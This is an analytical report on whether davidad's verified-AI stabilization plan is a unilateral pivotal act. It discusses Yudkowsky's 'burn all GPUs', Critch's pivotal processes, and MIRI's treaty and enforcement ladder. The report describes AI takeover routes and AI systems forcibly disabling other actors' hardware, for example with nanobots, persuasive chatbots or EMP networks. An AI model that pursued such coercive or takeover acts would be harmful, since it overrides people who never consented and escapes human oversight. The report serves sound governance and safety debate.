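# Whether using verified AI to stabilize the world would be a unilateral pivotal act

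## The proposal and the charge against it

A verified AI system comes with a mathematical proof that it will satisfy a written safety specification. The proof relies on a world model, a mathematical description of the system's surroundings, and can be no better than that description. Power grids, medical devices and aircraft are obvious places to use such systems because failures there are expensive or deadly. Some researchers also hope that a sufficiently capable verified system could end the acute risk period, the time during which newly built AI could cause a global catastrophe and no adequate protection exists.

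David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, is the researcher behind the best-known plan for using verified AI to stabilize the world. His essay *AI Neorealism* listed several routes to catastrophe. An obedient AI could help a small group take over the world, or an AI with its own goals could take over by itself. AI could also buy up the means of production through a long series of individually innocent trades, persuade people to adopt its goals, or push rival armies into striking first. In some of these cases the AI does exactly what its owners want, so the danger does not depend on one laboratory making a mistake. Even if one company made its own AI perfectly safe, the acute risk period could continue, because someone else could still build a dangerous system a year later. Ending the period requires changing the situation for everyone, either by protecting people from dangerous AI or by stopping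 its construction. In this report, stabilization means any use of AI with that aim.

Changing the situation for everyone raises the question of permission. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), David Dalrymple, known as davidad, asked what strategy would best produce an AI system that "helps us ethically end the acute risk period" without creating catastrophic risks worse than the status quo. The word "ethically" matters a good deal, but he did not define it there. The nearest thing to a definition is the test of a good strategy in *AI Neorealism*. Under that test, a strategy should leave a coalition better off by its members' own well-informed preferences, and the coalition should be big enough to carry the strategy out. Dalrymple described "big enough" as roughly a weighted majority of the decision-makers who matter strategically for AI, so the test does not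 count people with no strategic weight. A "pivotal act" is usually pictured as one actor forcibly stopping everyone else from building dangerous AI, and a sceptic can fairly ask whether the plan amounts to the same thing with proofs and negotiations added.

### From world model to deployment

The Open Agency Architecture separates learning how the world works, learning what people want, planning, and acting, which a single trained AI model usually does together. Its name comes from Eric Drexler's open agency model. Dalrymple's precedent for the design is MuZero, a game-playing program that plans against a model of the game. In *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, a 2023 explanation that Dalrymple proofread, Kolly and Segerie say the result is more like an international organization than a single agent.

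The work begins with AI services writing formal models of how the world behaves, which people review much as programmers review one another's code. Kolly and Segerie make quantum chemistry the lowest layer, with a separate layer of theory for each larger scale. Version-control software records every edit, which stakeholders have approved it, and where they have agreed to disagree. Other services look for events that the models permit but that would astonish a human expert, since these often point to an error.

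Science leaves much uncertain, so the description is a set of models. Mathematically, it is a set C of probability distributions over possible histories, and a guarantee has to hold for the least favourable one. If H is some harm and ε is the highest probability of it that people will tolerate, the system must satisfy P(H) ≤ ε for every P in C. For example, if the chance that a policy causes a blackout is one in a million under one model and one in a hundred under another, nobody can prove a bound better than one in a hundred. Dalrymple took this approach from infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning under kinds of uncertainty that nobody can quantify.

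A second group of AI services then helps people express their preferences in the formal language of the world model. Some of these services search for scenarios that satisfy every stated preference but that people would hate. Most of the preferences are prohibitions, which Dalrymple hopes to define in terms of boundary violations. Protecting the boundary around a human body, for example, would cover death by violence or pandemic but not by cancer, which happens inside the boundary. He does not try to capture everything that people value. Kolly and Segerie add that a few of the preferences would describe the large change in the world that the system has to bring about.

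Given a world model and a list of wishes, a learning algorithm searches for policies (complete rules for how to act in each situation) that do well under many different weightings of the wishes. A verified simulator finds ways the current policy could go wrong, which the algorithm uses in its search. A model checker, a program that proves statements about every possible run of a system, then puts bounds on how the policy will perform. AI guides the checker's search, but it can affect only how long the checking takes, not whether the answer is correct, so the AI doesn't need to be trusted.

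If several policies pass, a bargaining solver computes what each is worth to each stakeholder and picks one where no stakeholder could gain without another losing. The stakeholders then receive reports on the chosen policy and on where the world is heading without it, and they decide whether to deploy it. davidad proposed making this decision by weighted majority vote, or by any other procedure that a weighted majority prefers.

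The deployed policy works at a high level of abstraction and hands concrete tasks to narrow agents with short time limits. Kolly and Segerie give the example of a minute for a narrow agent and a week for the top-level policy, after which the people in charge could delete the policy and start again. Dalrymple wrote in his draft that the founding coalition might set the top-level limit at "some number of decades", weighing the harm of locking the world in for that long against the time needed for a fuller solution. A week's mandate is close to a trial, but one of several decades would bind people who were children when the coalition voted, and the coalition alone would have chosen its length.

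The plan rests on four hypotheses. The first, which Dalrymple calls the Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis, is that people can build a world model that is accurate enough to end the acute risk period and that human experts still fully understand. The Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis is that some list of things to avoid is enough to make existential catastrophe improbable, without a full theory of human values. Dalrymple compares this to a person who knows nothing about music but can protect her ears by keeping the volume under 80 decibels. The Model-Checking Feasibility Hypothesis is that the proofs become practical early enough that a sufficient coalition would gain by switching to the method. The Time-Bounded Optimization Thesis is that designers can train capable agents to finish by a deadline, so that no agent entrenches itself.

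All four hypotheses are conjectures, and Segerie, in a later review of the plan, regretted that nobody had built even a toy version. Dalrymple's defence was that a false hypothesis would become apparent before deployment, so the attempt would fail without causing a catastrophe. That addresses the risk of accidents, but a coalition could confirm all four hypotheses and still have no right to impose the result on anyone outside it. The third hypothesis comes closest to addressing whether the coalition has that right, because it includes a condition about who benefits, but the beneficiaries it mentions are the coalition's own members.

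### The gatekeeper

In March 2024 Dalrymple added a note to the 2022 draft calling it largely outdated. He had stopped using "Open Agency Architecture" as a proper name, though he still regarded his newer work as an architecture of that type. He laid out that work in *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), a research programme for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body where he was a programme director. The programme changed its aim again in 2025 and 2026.

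The 2024 thesis centres on a gatekeeper, an AI system that works out what another AI agent's actions would lead to in the real world and lets that agent act only within limits that people have agreed on. Building one requires three adaptations of existing frontier models. The first helps experts write the world model and the safety specification for a particular task. The second searches for proofs and produces proof certificates that a simple, trusted program can check without knowing how the AI found the proof. The third is a training process that turns a powerful model into a neural network whose behaviour is easier to verify. If verification of the main policy fails at some moment, control should pass to a backup policy that performs less well but has stronger guarantees.

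A gatekeeper of this sort oversees one application at a time, and Dalrymple proposed modest early demonstrations: balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains, and planning clinical trials. He still gave stakeholders a role in the revised plan, setting aside money for teams of social scientists to design ways for diverse groups to deliberate about acceptable risks and decide for or against each deployment. He also kept the earlier plan's large ambition, writing that one eventual use of these systems is defending humanity against "rogue AIs" well enough to bring the risk down to an acceptable level, after which it would be safe to release the full potential of superhuman agents.

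Dalrymple also argued that powerful actors might agree to this path. In his model, two players each choose between safe designs and mainstream AI. Under some assumptions about accident risk, cooperation is a rational choice for both if the safe route takes less than about 15 years and yields more than about 5 per cent of the economic value of unconstrained AI in the meantime. Because a safe design would be "multilateralist" by his definition, Dalrymple assumed that the player who loses the race to build it still enjoys at least 99 per cent of the winner's benefit. The model therefore cannot show that the loser would do well, since that is one of its premises. It also has no third player to represent a country that neither races nor signs an agreement.

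### What happens to other people's AI

Dalrymple described in detail how to choose and check a policy. He wrote far less about what the policy would do to AI projects outside the coalition, so the reader has to infer it from a few scattered phrases.

In replies to readers of the 2022 draft, he explained that he would have preferred to wait until people could trust AI systems as virtuous moral agents. But he feared that somebody would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) first unless there was also a plan for an "anti-AGI defensive TAI". TAI is transformative AI, a system powerful enough to remake society. Although he called the system defensive, "anti-AGI" suggests that it would hold off general AI as such, which could include the project of a government that sincerely believes its own system is safe.

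A footnote in the same draft discusses the safety specification, which lists features of the world that have to stay near zero, all of them signs of catastrophe. For an initial fixed period, while the system is "building planetary-scale infrastructure", Dalrymple would score only the effects of the system's own actions. He did not explain what the infrastructure is. The time limit suggests that once the period is over, every catastrophe counts against the system, whoever causes it. The system would then have to make other people's dangerous AI harmless by some means, and a proof that it meets the specification would be a proof that those means work. The gatekeeper of 2024 starts from a narrower position, because Dalrymple wanted specifications during the programme to concentrate on harm arising from within the system itself. A controller that only has to avoid causing blackouts has no reason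 to interfere with other people's computers. The question of legitimacy arises when a system goes from doing no harm to preventing harm by others, which is the step from safety to stabilization.

Only Kolly and Segerie give concrete examples. Their agenda-setting software helps stakeholders choose which "pivotal processes" to follow, and they mention nanobots everywhere and a very persuasive chatbot as passing illustrations. Both are awkward examples for a plan that rests on agreement. Nanobots everywhere would enter the territory of countries that had voted no or had never had a vote. A very persuasive chatbot would influence the same people whose free agreement is supposed to justify its release.

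Before deployment, the plan relies on rivals cooperating voluntarily. Kolly and Segerie estimate that the major laboratories would have to agree to stop building larger models for at least a year during the work. Dalrymple's roadmap, as they report it, began with commitments by the laboratories and led to an international consortium by 2029. In the 2024 thesis he sought cooperation among strategic players and joint work between Britain and other countries. None of this settles what the finished system may do to a laboratory or government that stays out. Dalrymple may have left that open on purpose, since the architecture lets the stakeholders choose the policy. The architecture therefore permits force whenever the stakeholders' bargain includes it and the specification does not forbid it.

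### Two readings of "pivotal act"

A critic who calls the proposal a "pivotal act" could be making either of two quite different accusations. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defined "pivotal" on Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many entries on AI alignment. The word first covered any event that would make a large difference a billion years later, including an AI taking over the universe. Researchers kept needing a word for only the good cases, so usage narrowed in late 2021. Arbital's *Pivotal act* now reserves the term for actions that make a large positive difference on that scale, by securing a win or making one drastically more likely.

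The same page uses a metaphor to explain why ordinary good works fall short. The world keeps drawing cards from a deck until one ends the game, and the deck contains a few aces, which represent superintelligences. Slowing the dealer by one per cent changes little, but a card that raises the share of good aces from 10 to 90 per cent would be pivotal. A joker that permanently keeps every ace from appearing would be "astronomically significant", Arbital's broader term for events that matter on this scale, good or bad. Arbital does not call the joker pivotal because its effect is not necessarily good.

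This definition concerns only an act's effect, not who performs it or with whose permission. Arbital's list of potential pivotal acts includes preventing the origin of all hostile superintelligences, which sounds forcible. But it also includes an AI that copies fifty human researchers into computers and runs them ten thousand times faster than normal so that they have time to solve the alignment problem, which stops nobody from building anything. A unified world government with strong monitoring of dangerous technologies would be far more coercive, yet it appears only among the borderline cases. Arbital marks the term as "guarded" and warns people not to stretch it, but the concern is grant-seekers who present minor work as decisive.

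In *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, a LessWrong contributor recalled hearing the term only from 2020 on, and much more often after MIRI published a series of conversations in 2021. The contributor suspected that most people who used it had picked it up from context without reading the definition. That context included Yudkowsky's memorable example of using a powerful AI to burn all GPUs, the chips on which AI runs, so that no competitor could destroy the world a few months later. A reader could easily conclude from this example that a pivotal act is something one laboratory does to all the others.

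Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) turned this second sense into an explicit distinction. He worried about attempts to get the whole change from a single "agent-like entity", whether a person, an institution or an AI system, though he did not object to humanity changing course. His example was an "AI immune system" that would combine far better security across the internet with a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that seemed to be running rogue AI agents. If one institution imposed this network on the world, Critch would call it a pivotal act. If several states and companies each designed, built and installed parts of it, he would call it a pivotal process, even if the machines were identical.

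If a pivotal act is defined by its effect, any successful stabilization is one. Calling Dalrymple's plan a pivotal act in this sense only restates his aim, and it need not be a criticism. Segerie wrote in his review that this was the only plan he knew of that could produce an AI capable of a "true pivotal act", and he counted it in the plan's favour that the act might be "somewhat ethical/democratic" compared with other versions. The term becomes an accusation if it is defined by authorship, because it then means that one actor or bloc imposes the change on people who have not agreed to it. The accusation would be wrong if the bargaining and the vote really made the deployment the act of everyone concerned, rather than of a coalition imposing it on everybody else.

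### Two questions

How many parties carry out a plan cannot be all that matters, however. In his reply to Critch, Yudkowsky asked who would run the pulse emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused monitoring. He considered his own phrase about burning GPUs more honest because it was openly frightening. Critch had set aside the details of the network to discuss how it might come about, so the reply does not refute his distinction. It does show that many parties acting together can treat an outsider as harshly as a single party would.

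Who decides is therefore a separate question from what happens to those who refuse. A single actor, a coalition, or everyone affected could make the decision. Those who refuse might be protected along with everybody else, lose access to inputs such as advanced chips, or have their projects disabled. The grid below combines the two questions to help compare the arguments. It is original to this report, and its entries are illustrations, not forecasts.

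| Who decides | Refusers protected | Refusers denied inputs | Refusers disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One actor | A company repairs security flaws worldwide and gives the repairs to everyone | A state that controls the supply of chips cuts off foreign laboratories | A laboratory burns every GPU but its own |
| A coalition | Allied states share vaccines and software defences with non-members | Allied states sell advanced chips only to one another | Allied states operate pulse emitters that reach across borders |
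| All affected | A world body pays for defences that cover dissenters too | A world body withholds chips from countries that reject inspection | A world body shuts down a project in a country that voted no |

"All affected" means that everyone with something at stake has a say, directly or through a representative. It cannot mean that everyone must agree, because then the only ones refusing would be those who had agreed and later changed their minds. A country that refuses may decline to join but build nothing dangerous, or it may insist on building. Cutting off a country that insists on building must be justified by the danger it creates for others, while cutting off one that only declines to join would be punishment for not signing.

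A coalition can also act unilaterally. If thirty states agree among themselves and impose their decision on a thirty-first, they have acted without its consent, however fairly they bargained with each other. Critch's distinction between acts and processes separates the rows of the grid, and Yudkowsky's reply concerns the columns.

Dalrymple's proposal is not yet specific enough to classify, because it leaves open who would act and what they would do. At different points he wrote of a "founding coalition", an "implementation-adequate coalition" and "stakeholders", which could be anything from a handful of governments and companies to representatives of all humanity. A defensive system could mean better security for everyone or the power to switch off a foreign data centre, and either would count as ending the acute risk period if it worked.

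## The case that someone must be ready to stop the others

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that no mild measure would end the acute risk period. He gave his reasons in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of arguments that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, holds much the same view, and the two published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. If they are right, somebody will have to stop other people's AI projects, and the first question about any plan is whether it is strong enough to do that.

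The argument starts from how quickly the ability to build dangerous AI would spread. Yudkowsky estimated that two years after the leading group could destroy the world, five others could too. He wrote that chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so weaker and weaker groups become able to do the same.

One careless group is then enough to kill everyone. Engineers usually learn to make a technology safe by watching early versions fail, but nobody would be left to learn from that failure, so each group would have to succeed on its first dangerous attempt. Suppose, for illustration, that five groups each have an independent 10 per cent chance per year of making a fatal mistake. The chance of getting through one year is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, and the chance of getting through five years is about 7 per cent. If four gave up for good and the fifth carried on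 as before, the chance of surviving twenty years would still be only about 12 per cent.

Persuasion might win over the four, but Yudkowsky doubted that it would reach the fifth. His example of a careless group in 2022 was Facebook AI Research, whose leaders, he wrote, openly disdained talk of AI safety. Using an AI to post scientifically literate arguments on Twitter might improve public debate, but he did not expect it to stop a laboratory like that. He argued that setting a good example would not help either, because building something as safe as a sponge leaves competitors free to destroy the world six months later. He concluded that whoever first has a powerful AI under control must use it for a task big enough to stop the rest, while the number of such actors is "few or one".

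### No pivotal weak acts

Many people have looked for a gentler option, which Yudkowsky calls a "pivotal weak act". It would use an AI too weak to be dangerous to prevent any other AI from destroying the world a year later, and it would have to be something people cannot already do without the AI. He believes that no act meets all three conditions. The other groups are about as capable as yours and do not want to be stopped. If you cannot stop them now, you need an AI that can work out things you cannot, and weakness alone no longer makes an AI that capable safe. He compared such an AI to a nuclear core, which stays safe only as long as its operators maintain the properties that prevent a meltdown.

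Yudkowsky offered "burn all GPUs" as a measure of how much power the task requires, not as a recommendation. The machines would have to hunt down chips all over the world, in surroundings so complicated that making the machines safe would be needlessly hard. But he expected every real candidate to lie outside the Overton window, the range of ideas that people can propose in public without being dismissed as extreme, so he chose an example he could disown. He called it a mild overestimate of the power required, and pointed out that otherwise burning the GPUs would be the smallest sufficient act and therefore the right answer. The example also gives a test for AI safety proposals, which is whether the method would work on a system able to shut down every GPU in the world. Yudkowsky thinks that many clever proposals fail this test, because the method either cannot handle so powerful a system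 or gives no reason to trust it.

An engineer can use a yardstick like this without knowing what the final act will be. Leaving the act unspecified is a more serious problem for legitimacy, because nobody can agree to an act that its supporters will not describe, and outsiders cannot judge whether the force would be proportionate. Andrew Critch objects to planning such acts at all.

### What this implies for verified AI

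Like the sponge, a verified controller for an electricity grid falls short of Yudkowsky's standard, because it does nothing to stop a laboratory elsewhere from building dangerous AI. A verified system that could end the acute risk period would need to be very powerful. One commenter who summarized Dalrymple's draft expected that the policy produced by the proof search would probably be a highly capable AGI.

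Dalrymple therefore accepts that the system will be powerful, and relies on the proof rather than on weakness for assurance that it is safe. He does not claim to have found a pivotal weak act. In Yudkowsky's comparison, the proof is part of the reactor's design. The proof would make the system less likely to kill anyone by accident, and the stakeholders' bargaining would mean more people had approved it. Both would partly reassure a laboratory that wanted to go on building, but it would still have to stop. On this view, the deployment is a pivotal act because of its effect, however safe or widely approved it is.

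If only the effect counts, that is correct. But the argument doesn't depend on who does the stopping, so a coalition of thirty states would satisfy it as well as a single company would. One actor would have to work alone only if the leader's advantage will run out before it can get anybody's agreement. The argument also assumes that no protection would be good enough to make stopping people unnecessary.

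### Soares's objection and the stop-gap reply

The comments under Dalrymple's 2022 draft include a blunt version of the charge under Soares's name, describing a plan to avoid the hard part of AI safety by having "humans + narrow AI services perform the pivotal act". Soares wrote this about somebody else's plan, in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (Soares, 2022), which appeared that July, before the draft existed. He was answering an imaginary version of Eric Drexler, who favours dividing AI into many limited services, and he warned readers that he might be misrepresenting the people in his dialogues. Dalrymple had filled his comment section with questions he expected, one of which asked how he would answer "predicted objections from Nate Soares".

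Soares's objection was also about feasibility rather than consent. He thought dividing AI into services would fail in one of two ways. Either the services would lack the core of intelligence and achieve little, or one of them would contain so much of it that the whole safety problem would return inside that service. He also expected undivided systems to end the world before humans with limited services could save it. He called what those humans would do a pivotal act without arguing for the label, because he thought any plan that saves the world includes one.

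In his reply, davidad agreed that one component would contain "enough AGI" to be dangerous. This component would do the planning, directed by formal specifications and model checking. He also did not mind being accused of going around the central problem, if that problem meant building a system that humanity would be happy to defer to forever. More ambitious work on human values would have to follow later. He described his plan as a compromise because of short timelines and slow theoretical progress, and in a footnote called it a "stop-gap transformative AI that just forestalls catastrophic risk" while that work continues.

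Another commenter answered that the hard part is building a system that learns things you do not know, in order to do something impressive in the real world, without killing you, and that deferring forever was never the central problem. Dalrymple replied that the world model would mostly consolidate science that people already understand. The faster-than-human ingenuity would go into engineering, during planning, where every result has to pass the checker. This answers the safety objection if his hypotheses about proofs are true.

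The stop-gap reply is a weaker answer to the charge of imposing the arrangement on outsiders. The plan to make it temporary does help, because people often accept restrictions for a few years that they would reject as permanent. But Yudkowsky wants a pivotal act to do exactly what the stop-gap would do, which is hold off the danger until researchers finish their work. A country whose laboratories the system had disabled would still have been overruled, for a period that Dalrymple thought might last decades.

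### Testing the premises

All the premises are predictions, and some are much better supported than others. Members of MIRI's governance team have given estimates close to Yudkowsky's of how quickly others would catch up. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce a halt elsewhere, the next contender would probably catch up within a couple of years. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task.

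Yet the same researchers rely on facts that weaken the claim that chips are everywhere. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the proposed agreement, the bottlenecks are Nvidia, which designs most of the chips; TSMC, which makes them; and ASML, the only supplier of the machines TSMC uses. If a few governments control those companies, they can partly decide how many groups can build dangerous AI.

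Better algorithms are harder to contain than chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. Their agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and leave those below 10²² unmonitored. If that rate held, the hundredfold gap would close in a little over four years, and an unmonitored project could then train a system as capable as one that was prohibited at the start. Controlling chips would therefore only postpone the spread Yudkowsky predicted, which is why the agreement would also restrict research.

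The premise that a single failure would be catastrophic is the most disputed. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 per cent or more if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks. Yudkowsky's estimate is close to certainty. Scher and colleagues argue that even 10 per cent is unacceptable. That is a good reason to negotiate a treaty that others can help to write, but a much weaker reason for one group to disable everybody else's equipment. The expected loss might still be large enough to justify doing so, but the group would be using force based on an estimate that its targets reject.

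An agreement among states would most weaken the premise about persuasion. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that if all the powerful actors held back together, they would only delay the deadline, unless hardware and software progress both came to a severe halt across the whole Earth. He treated that condition as hopeless, but only on political grounds. His claim about pivotal weak acts doesn't rule out a treaty, because it concerns what people could do with a weak AI, and a treaty needs inspectors and customs officers instead. My invented numbers above also leave out this possibility, because I treated the five groups as independent, whereas a treaty that governments enforced would lower the risk from all of them at once.

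### What MIRI proposes now

MIRI now campaigns for an international agreement to stop, which Yudkowsky had treated as hopeless. The favoured scenario in its research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, is an "Off Switch", meaning the legal and technical means to restrict dangerous AI internationally, followed by a coordinated halt. Yudkowsky told the New York Times that he would call his book a success if it contributed to an effective treaty shutting AI down, as The Decoder reported in *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” researchers warn*. Under the draft agreement of November 2025, the United States and China would begin as the only members of an Executive Council that decides unanimously, and other countries would join later. Members would move any cluster of more than 16 top-grade chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. They would have to give a year's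 notice before leaving the agreement.

The institute has therefore given up, at least as its main strategy, the idea that one actor must use a superhuman machine to stop the others. One of its own arguments counts against that idea. Scher and colleagues warn that on the present course perhaps one to ten people would end up controlling the most powerful technology ever built. A laboratory that used its AI to stop all the others would deliberately put its leaders in that position.

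MIRI has not given up the use of force, though. *The Coalition* (2025), by its governance team, compares the agreement to the wartime alliance against Hitler. The team argues that some powerful actors will be so drawn to superintelligence that nothing will deter them, so the coalition must make it impossible for them to succeed. In a separate post on countries that stay out, MIRI describes measures that escalate from sanctions to cyber operations to seizing or disabling hardware, and that apply to members and non-members alike. Researchers who moved abroad to escape the rules would risk arrest.

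A country that never signed could thus have its data centres attacked under rules that two other countries wrote. MIRI's draft limits this power. Except in emergencies, a state must exhaust the alternatives first, and it must explain itself publicly, minimize other harm and stop when the dangerous work stops. The Executive Council reviews whether an attack was necessary and proportionate, but apparently only afterwards. If these reviews also require unanimity, either founder could block a finding against itself. Having a coalition decide instead of one actor makes the decision more legitimate, but it remains unilateral for the countries outside the coalition.

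The proposal would probably also require the coalition to stop Dalrymple's project, along with the others, until the halt ended. His 2024 plan begins by adapting existing frontier models, and the draft agreement would prohibit large retraining of that kind, with possible exceptions for narrow safety work. A grid controller might qualify for an exception, but a system strong enough to stabilize the world probably would not.

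Supporters of verified AI can reply that no such treaty exists. Scher and colleagues concede that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in 2025 to agree to one. But if governments cannot agree to limit chips, it is hard to see how they would agree on what a far more powerful machine should do to other countries. Dalrymple could best answer that a halt would require everyone to give something up, while under his plan each member would get a share of the benefits, so it might be easier to agree on. A country that wanted neither would still face a coalition prepared to stop it.

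## The case against planning to stop others by force

Andrew Critch, a mathematician who once worked at MIRI, accepts that a single careless AGI project could cause human extinction, but he thinks no laboratory should plan to stop the others. He argued in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) that such a plan does harm for years before anyone can carry it out, even if nobody ever does.

Critch was writing about institutions that intend to use AGI to shut down all other AGI projects "forcibly", meaning by any method that violates private property or the norms of public communication, or threatens to. His examples include hacking into competitors' computers to destroy their data, releasing tiny robots that wreck AI hardware without directly hurting anyone, and demonstrating a weapon and telling competitors to close "or else". He also includes using AI to mass-produce media campaigns that shut competitors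 down by legal means. The closure would be lawful, but he counts it as force because of how the developer brought it about. By that standard, the very persuasive chatbot that Kolly and Segerie mentioned in passing could also be a weapon.

### Harm from the intention alone

A developer with this plan has to hire people who will tolerate a hostile stance toward the rest of the world. Critch expected such people to distrust neighbouring institutions, which would then stop cooperating, and he thought the distrust would also spread inside the laboratory. As the staff grows and people leave for other jobs, it becomes less clear who "us" is, and a new employee with doubts starts to look like a possible defector. In his second essay he imagined being a chief executive who employs engineers willing to break into other companies. She would have to wonder whether one of them might leave with a thumb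 drive and use an AGI against her for his own idea of the greater good. If the team did get its weapon, it would feel pressure to use it before competitors could defend themselves.

Departing employees would also carry news of the plan to other laboratories, whose staff might fear being injured if a raid on their hardware went wrong. Each company would also believe that only one could survive the race, and that the winner would control the future and decide the right approach to safety. Critch expected both reactions to make people desperate and willing to take more risks.

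A plan to protect the world from reckless competitors could therefore make them more reckless. Suppose, with invented figures, that four rivals each have an independent 10 per cent chance per year of making a fatal mistake. The probability that all four avoid one for a year is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. If fear of the plan raises each rival's risk to 15 per cent before the planner has stopped anyone, that probability falls to about 52 per cent.

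Critch predicted these harms but gave no example of a laboratory that had suffered them. He wrote that the successful laboratories of 2022, including OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, did not seem to hold the philosophy he was criticizing. A laboratory that could disable everyone else's hardware would alarm its rivals even if it sincerely promised not to, because they could not check the promise. Announcing an intention to do so would probably alarm them more, but nobody has measured by how much.

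One commenter on the second essay thought the intention hardly mattered, because an organization with an aligned AGI would ask it what to do, and the AGI would talk its owners into or out of a pivotal act, whichever was best. But the harms Critch described would happen before there was an AGI to consult.

### The step that Critch rejects

Critch had heard the same argument for pivotal acts from dozens of people, and at least a dozen of those he met were serious. Like Yudkowsky's, the argument starts from the danger that if the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will kill everyone. It concludes that the first group should use its AGI to destroy the others' hardware, perhaps with nanotechnology that targets GPUs.

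Critch accepted the premises, except that he said the world, not the first group, would be letting the other projects continue. He called the argument fallacious because its conclusion follows only if nobody except the first group can respond. He expected AI companies to develop surprising capabilities well before AGI. The companies could show these to neutral, influential outsiders who had thought them impossible or harmless, and who could then help regulate the technology.

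A reader objected that supporters of pivotal acts had considered outsiders and given up on them. Saying that the United Nations should handle the problem does not help people who cannot make the United Nations care. The objection is fair, and it makes the dispute depend on whether outsiders will act in time. If they will not, the argument for pivotal acts no longer has a gap, although its conclusion may still be wrong for other reasons, such as the harms above.

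In a later comment, Critch wrote that since leaving MIRI around 2017, he had found that Uber drivers, academics and strangers at social events easily understood the danger. He complained that his point about outsiders had gone down very badly on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place. He asked whether people there had planned more drastic actions because they discounted what others might do. These conversations show that ordinary people can understand the worry, but not that governments will act on it. MIRI's later campaign for a treaty at least suggests that some of his opponents came to think persuasion was worth trying.

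### Many institutions instead of one

Critch thinks that humanity should develop ways of destroying hardware, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, and keep them for emergencies. His examples of an emergency were an AGI that had leaked onto the internet and an irresponsible nation developing AGI unsafely. So he would, in some circumstances, accept force against a country that had not agreed to it, but he objects to AGI developers planning to build and use these weapons themselves.

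Critch originally wrote of "legitimate" global regulation. A commenter complained that the word blurred different objections together, such as that a plan won't work or that some agency hasn't approved it. Critch agreed and wrote instead of regulation by a "broader base of consensual actors". The new wording shows that he cares about consent, but it refers to the consent of the regulators, who don't include the irresponsible nation.

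In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, published two months later, Critch quoted with approval the claim in *AGI Ruin* that nothing weak enough to be safe could stop everyone else's AGI. But he argued that if a single actor needs something that dangerous to change the world's course, people should not encourage single actors to try. Spreading the work among many institutions would let the change happen piece by piece. Laboratories would not have to hire people who think like villains, and the work would not keep alarming those around them. Critch admitted that coordinating so many parties would be very difficult and did not predict that they would succeed.

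A defender of pivotal acts who called himself Rob B answered that "safer" can mean two things. A project may be less likely to cause a disaster, or a disaster may be less likely to happen at all. For example, he said, the American regulator that blocked Covid-19 tests early in the pandemic prevented any harm the tests might have done but allowed much more harm from the lack of testing. Similarly, extra partners and procedures might delay the most careful laboratory until a careless one had finished. Rob B also opposed treating pivotal acts as shameful. If there is even a 10 per cent chance that humanity will need one, he would rather people discussed it openly for decades than improvised it at the last minute. This is a real drawback of Critch's position, since stigma may lead people to hide their intentions without giving them up.

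Another commenter put the chance that a planned pivotal act would be the solution at 2 to 5 per cent. Rob B gave the same range for a pivotal process. Neither explained how he reached his number, so the figures show little more than how much the two disagreed.

### Whether the "AI immune system" is a gentler name

The argument was most specific about Critch's example of a secure internet with a network of pulse emitters that shut down rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked about monitoring and violence, and assumed that a world dictatorship would run the emitters. He asked whether it would use AI drones to kill political leaders who opposed it, who would control the drones, and whether anyone could be sure the dictatorship would stay friendly to its citizens. He thought nobody could tell whether Critch's proposal was less frightening until Critch made it less vague.

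Yudkowsky added the dictatorship. Critch had divided the work among separate states and companies, and a police force in each country is not a world government. But Critch left out the details, which makes it hard to judge even how the network would come about. That depends on what it would do to a country that refused to take part.

Another commenter argued that a rule for recognizing a rogue AI will sometimes be wrong, and that a pulse emitter might in practice need something like a warhead. The commenter asked whether a system in the United States would fire a missile into China or Russia if the suspected AI were there.

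If each state installs emitters only on its own territory, nobody imposes anything on anyone else, but a rogue AI can still run in a country without emitters. Critch's network would then fail to protect the world unless every such country joined or was unable to run a dangerous AI. If members intervened there to close the gap, they would be doing to that country what a single laboratory would have done. Neither side settled whether enough countries would join, or whether controls on chips could make the gaps harmless. If neither is true, the network can protect the world only through a pivotal act by a coalition.

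### The same harms with proofs and a coalition

Critch does not appear to object to verified AI itself. Dalrymple's plan to define prohibitions as boundary violations draws on Critch's work on formalizing boundaries. In a 2023 roadmap for a prototype of the Open Agency Architecture, Turan, Collins and colleagues listed Critch as a reviewer. They also described a few days of experiments in which Critch, Dalrymple and two others trained a program to divide a continuous world into a finite number of states, as a model checker requires. Critch's review does not imply that he endorses the plan, and the prototype would start with tasks that would not frighten a rival, such as dividing up a public budget.

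Dalrymple also used Critch's vocabulary. *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023), in which he summarized how the architecture would address each problem, includes the problem that pivotal processes require dangerous capabilities, and links to Critch's essay. He answered that countries would have to negotiate and agree on the objectives of such a process, without creating a world government. The problem was still on the list that *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) used to sort the field's research.

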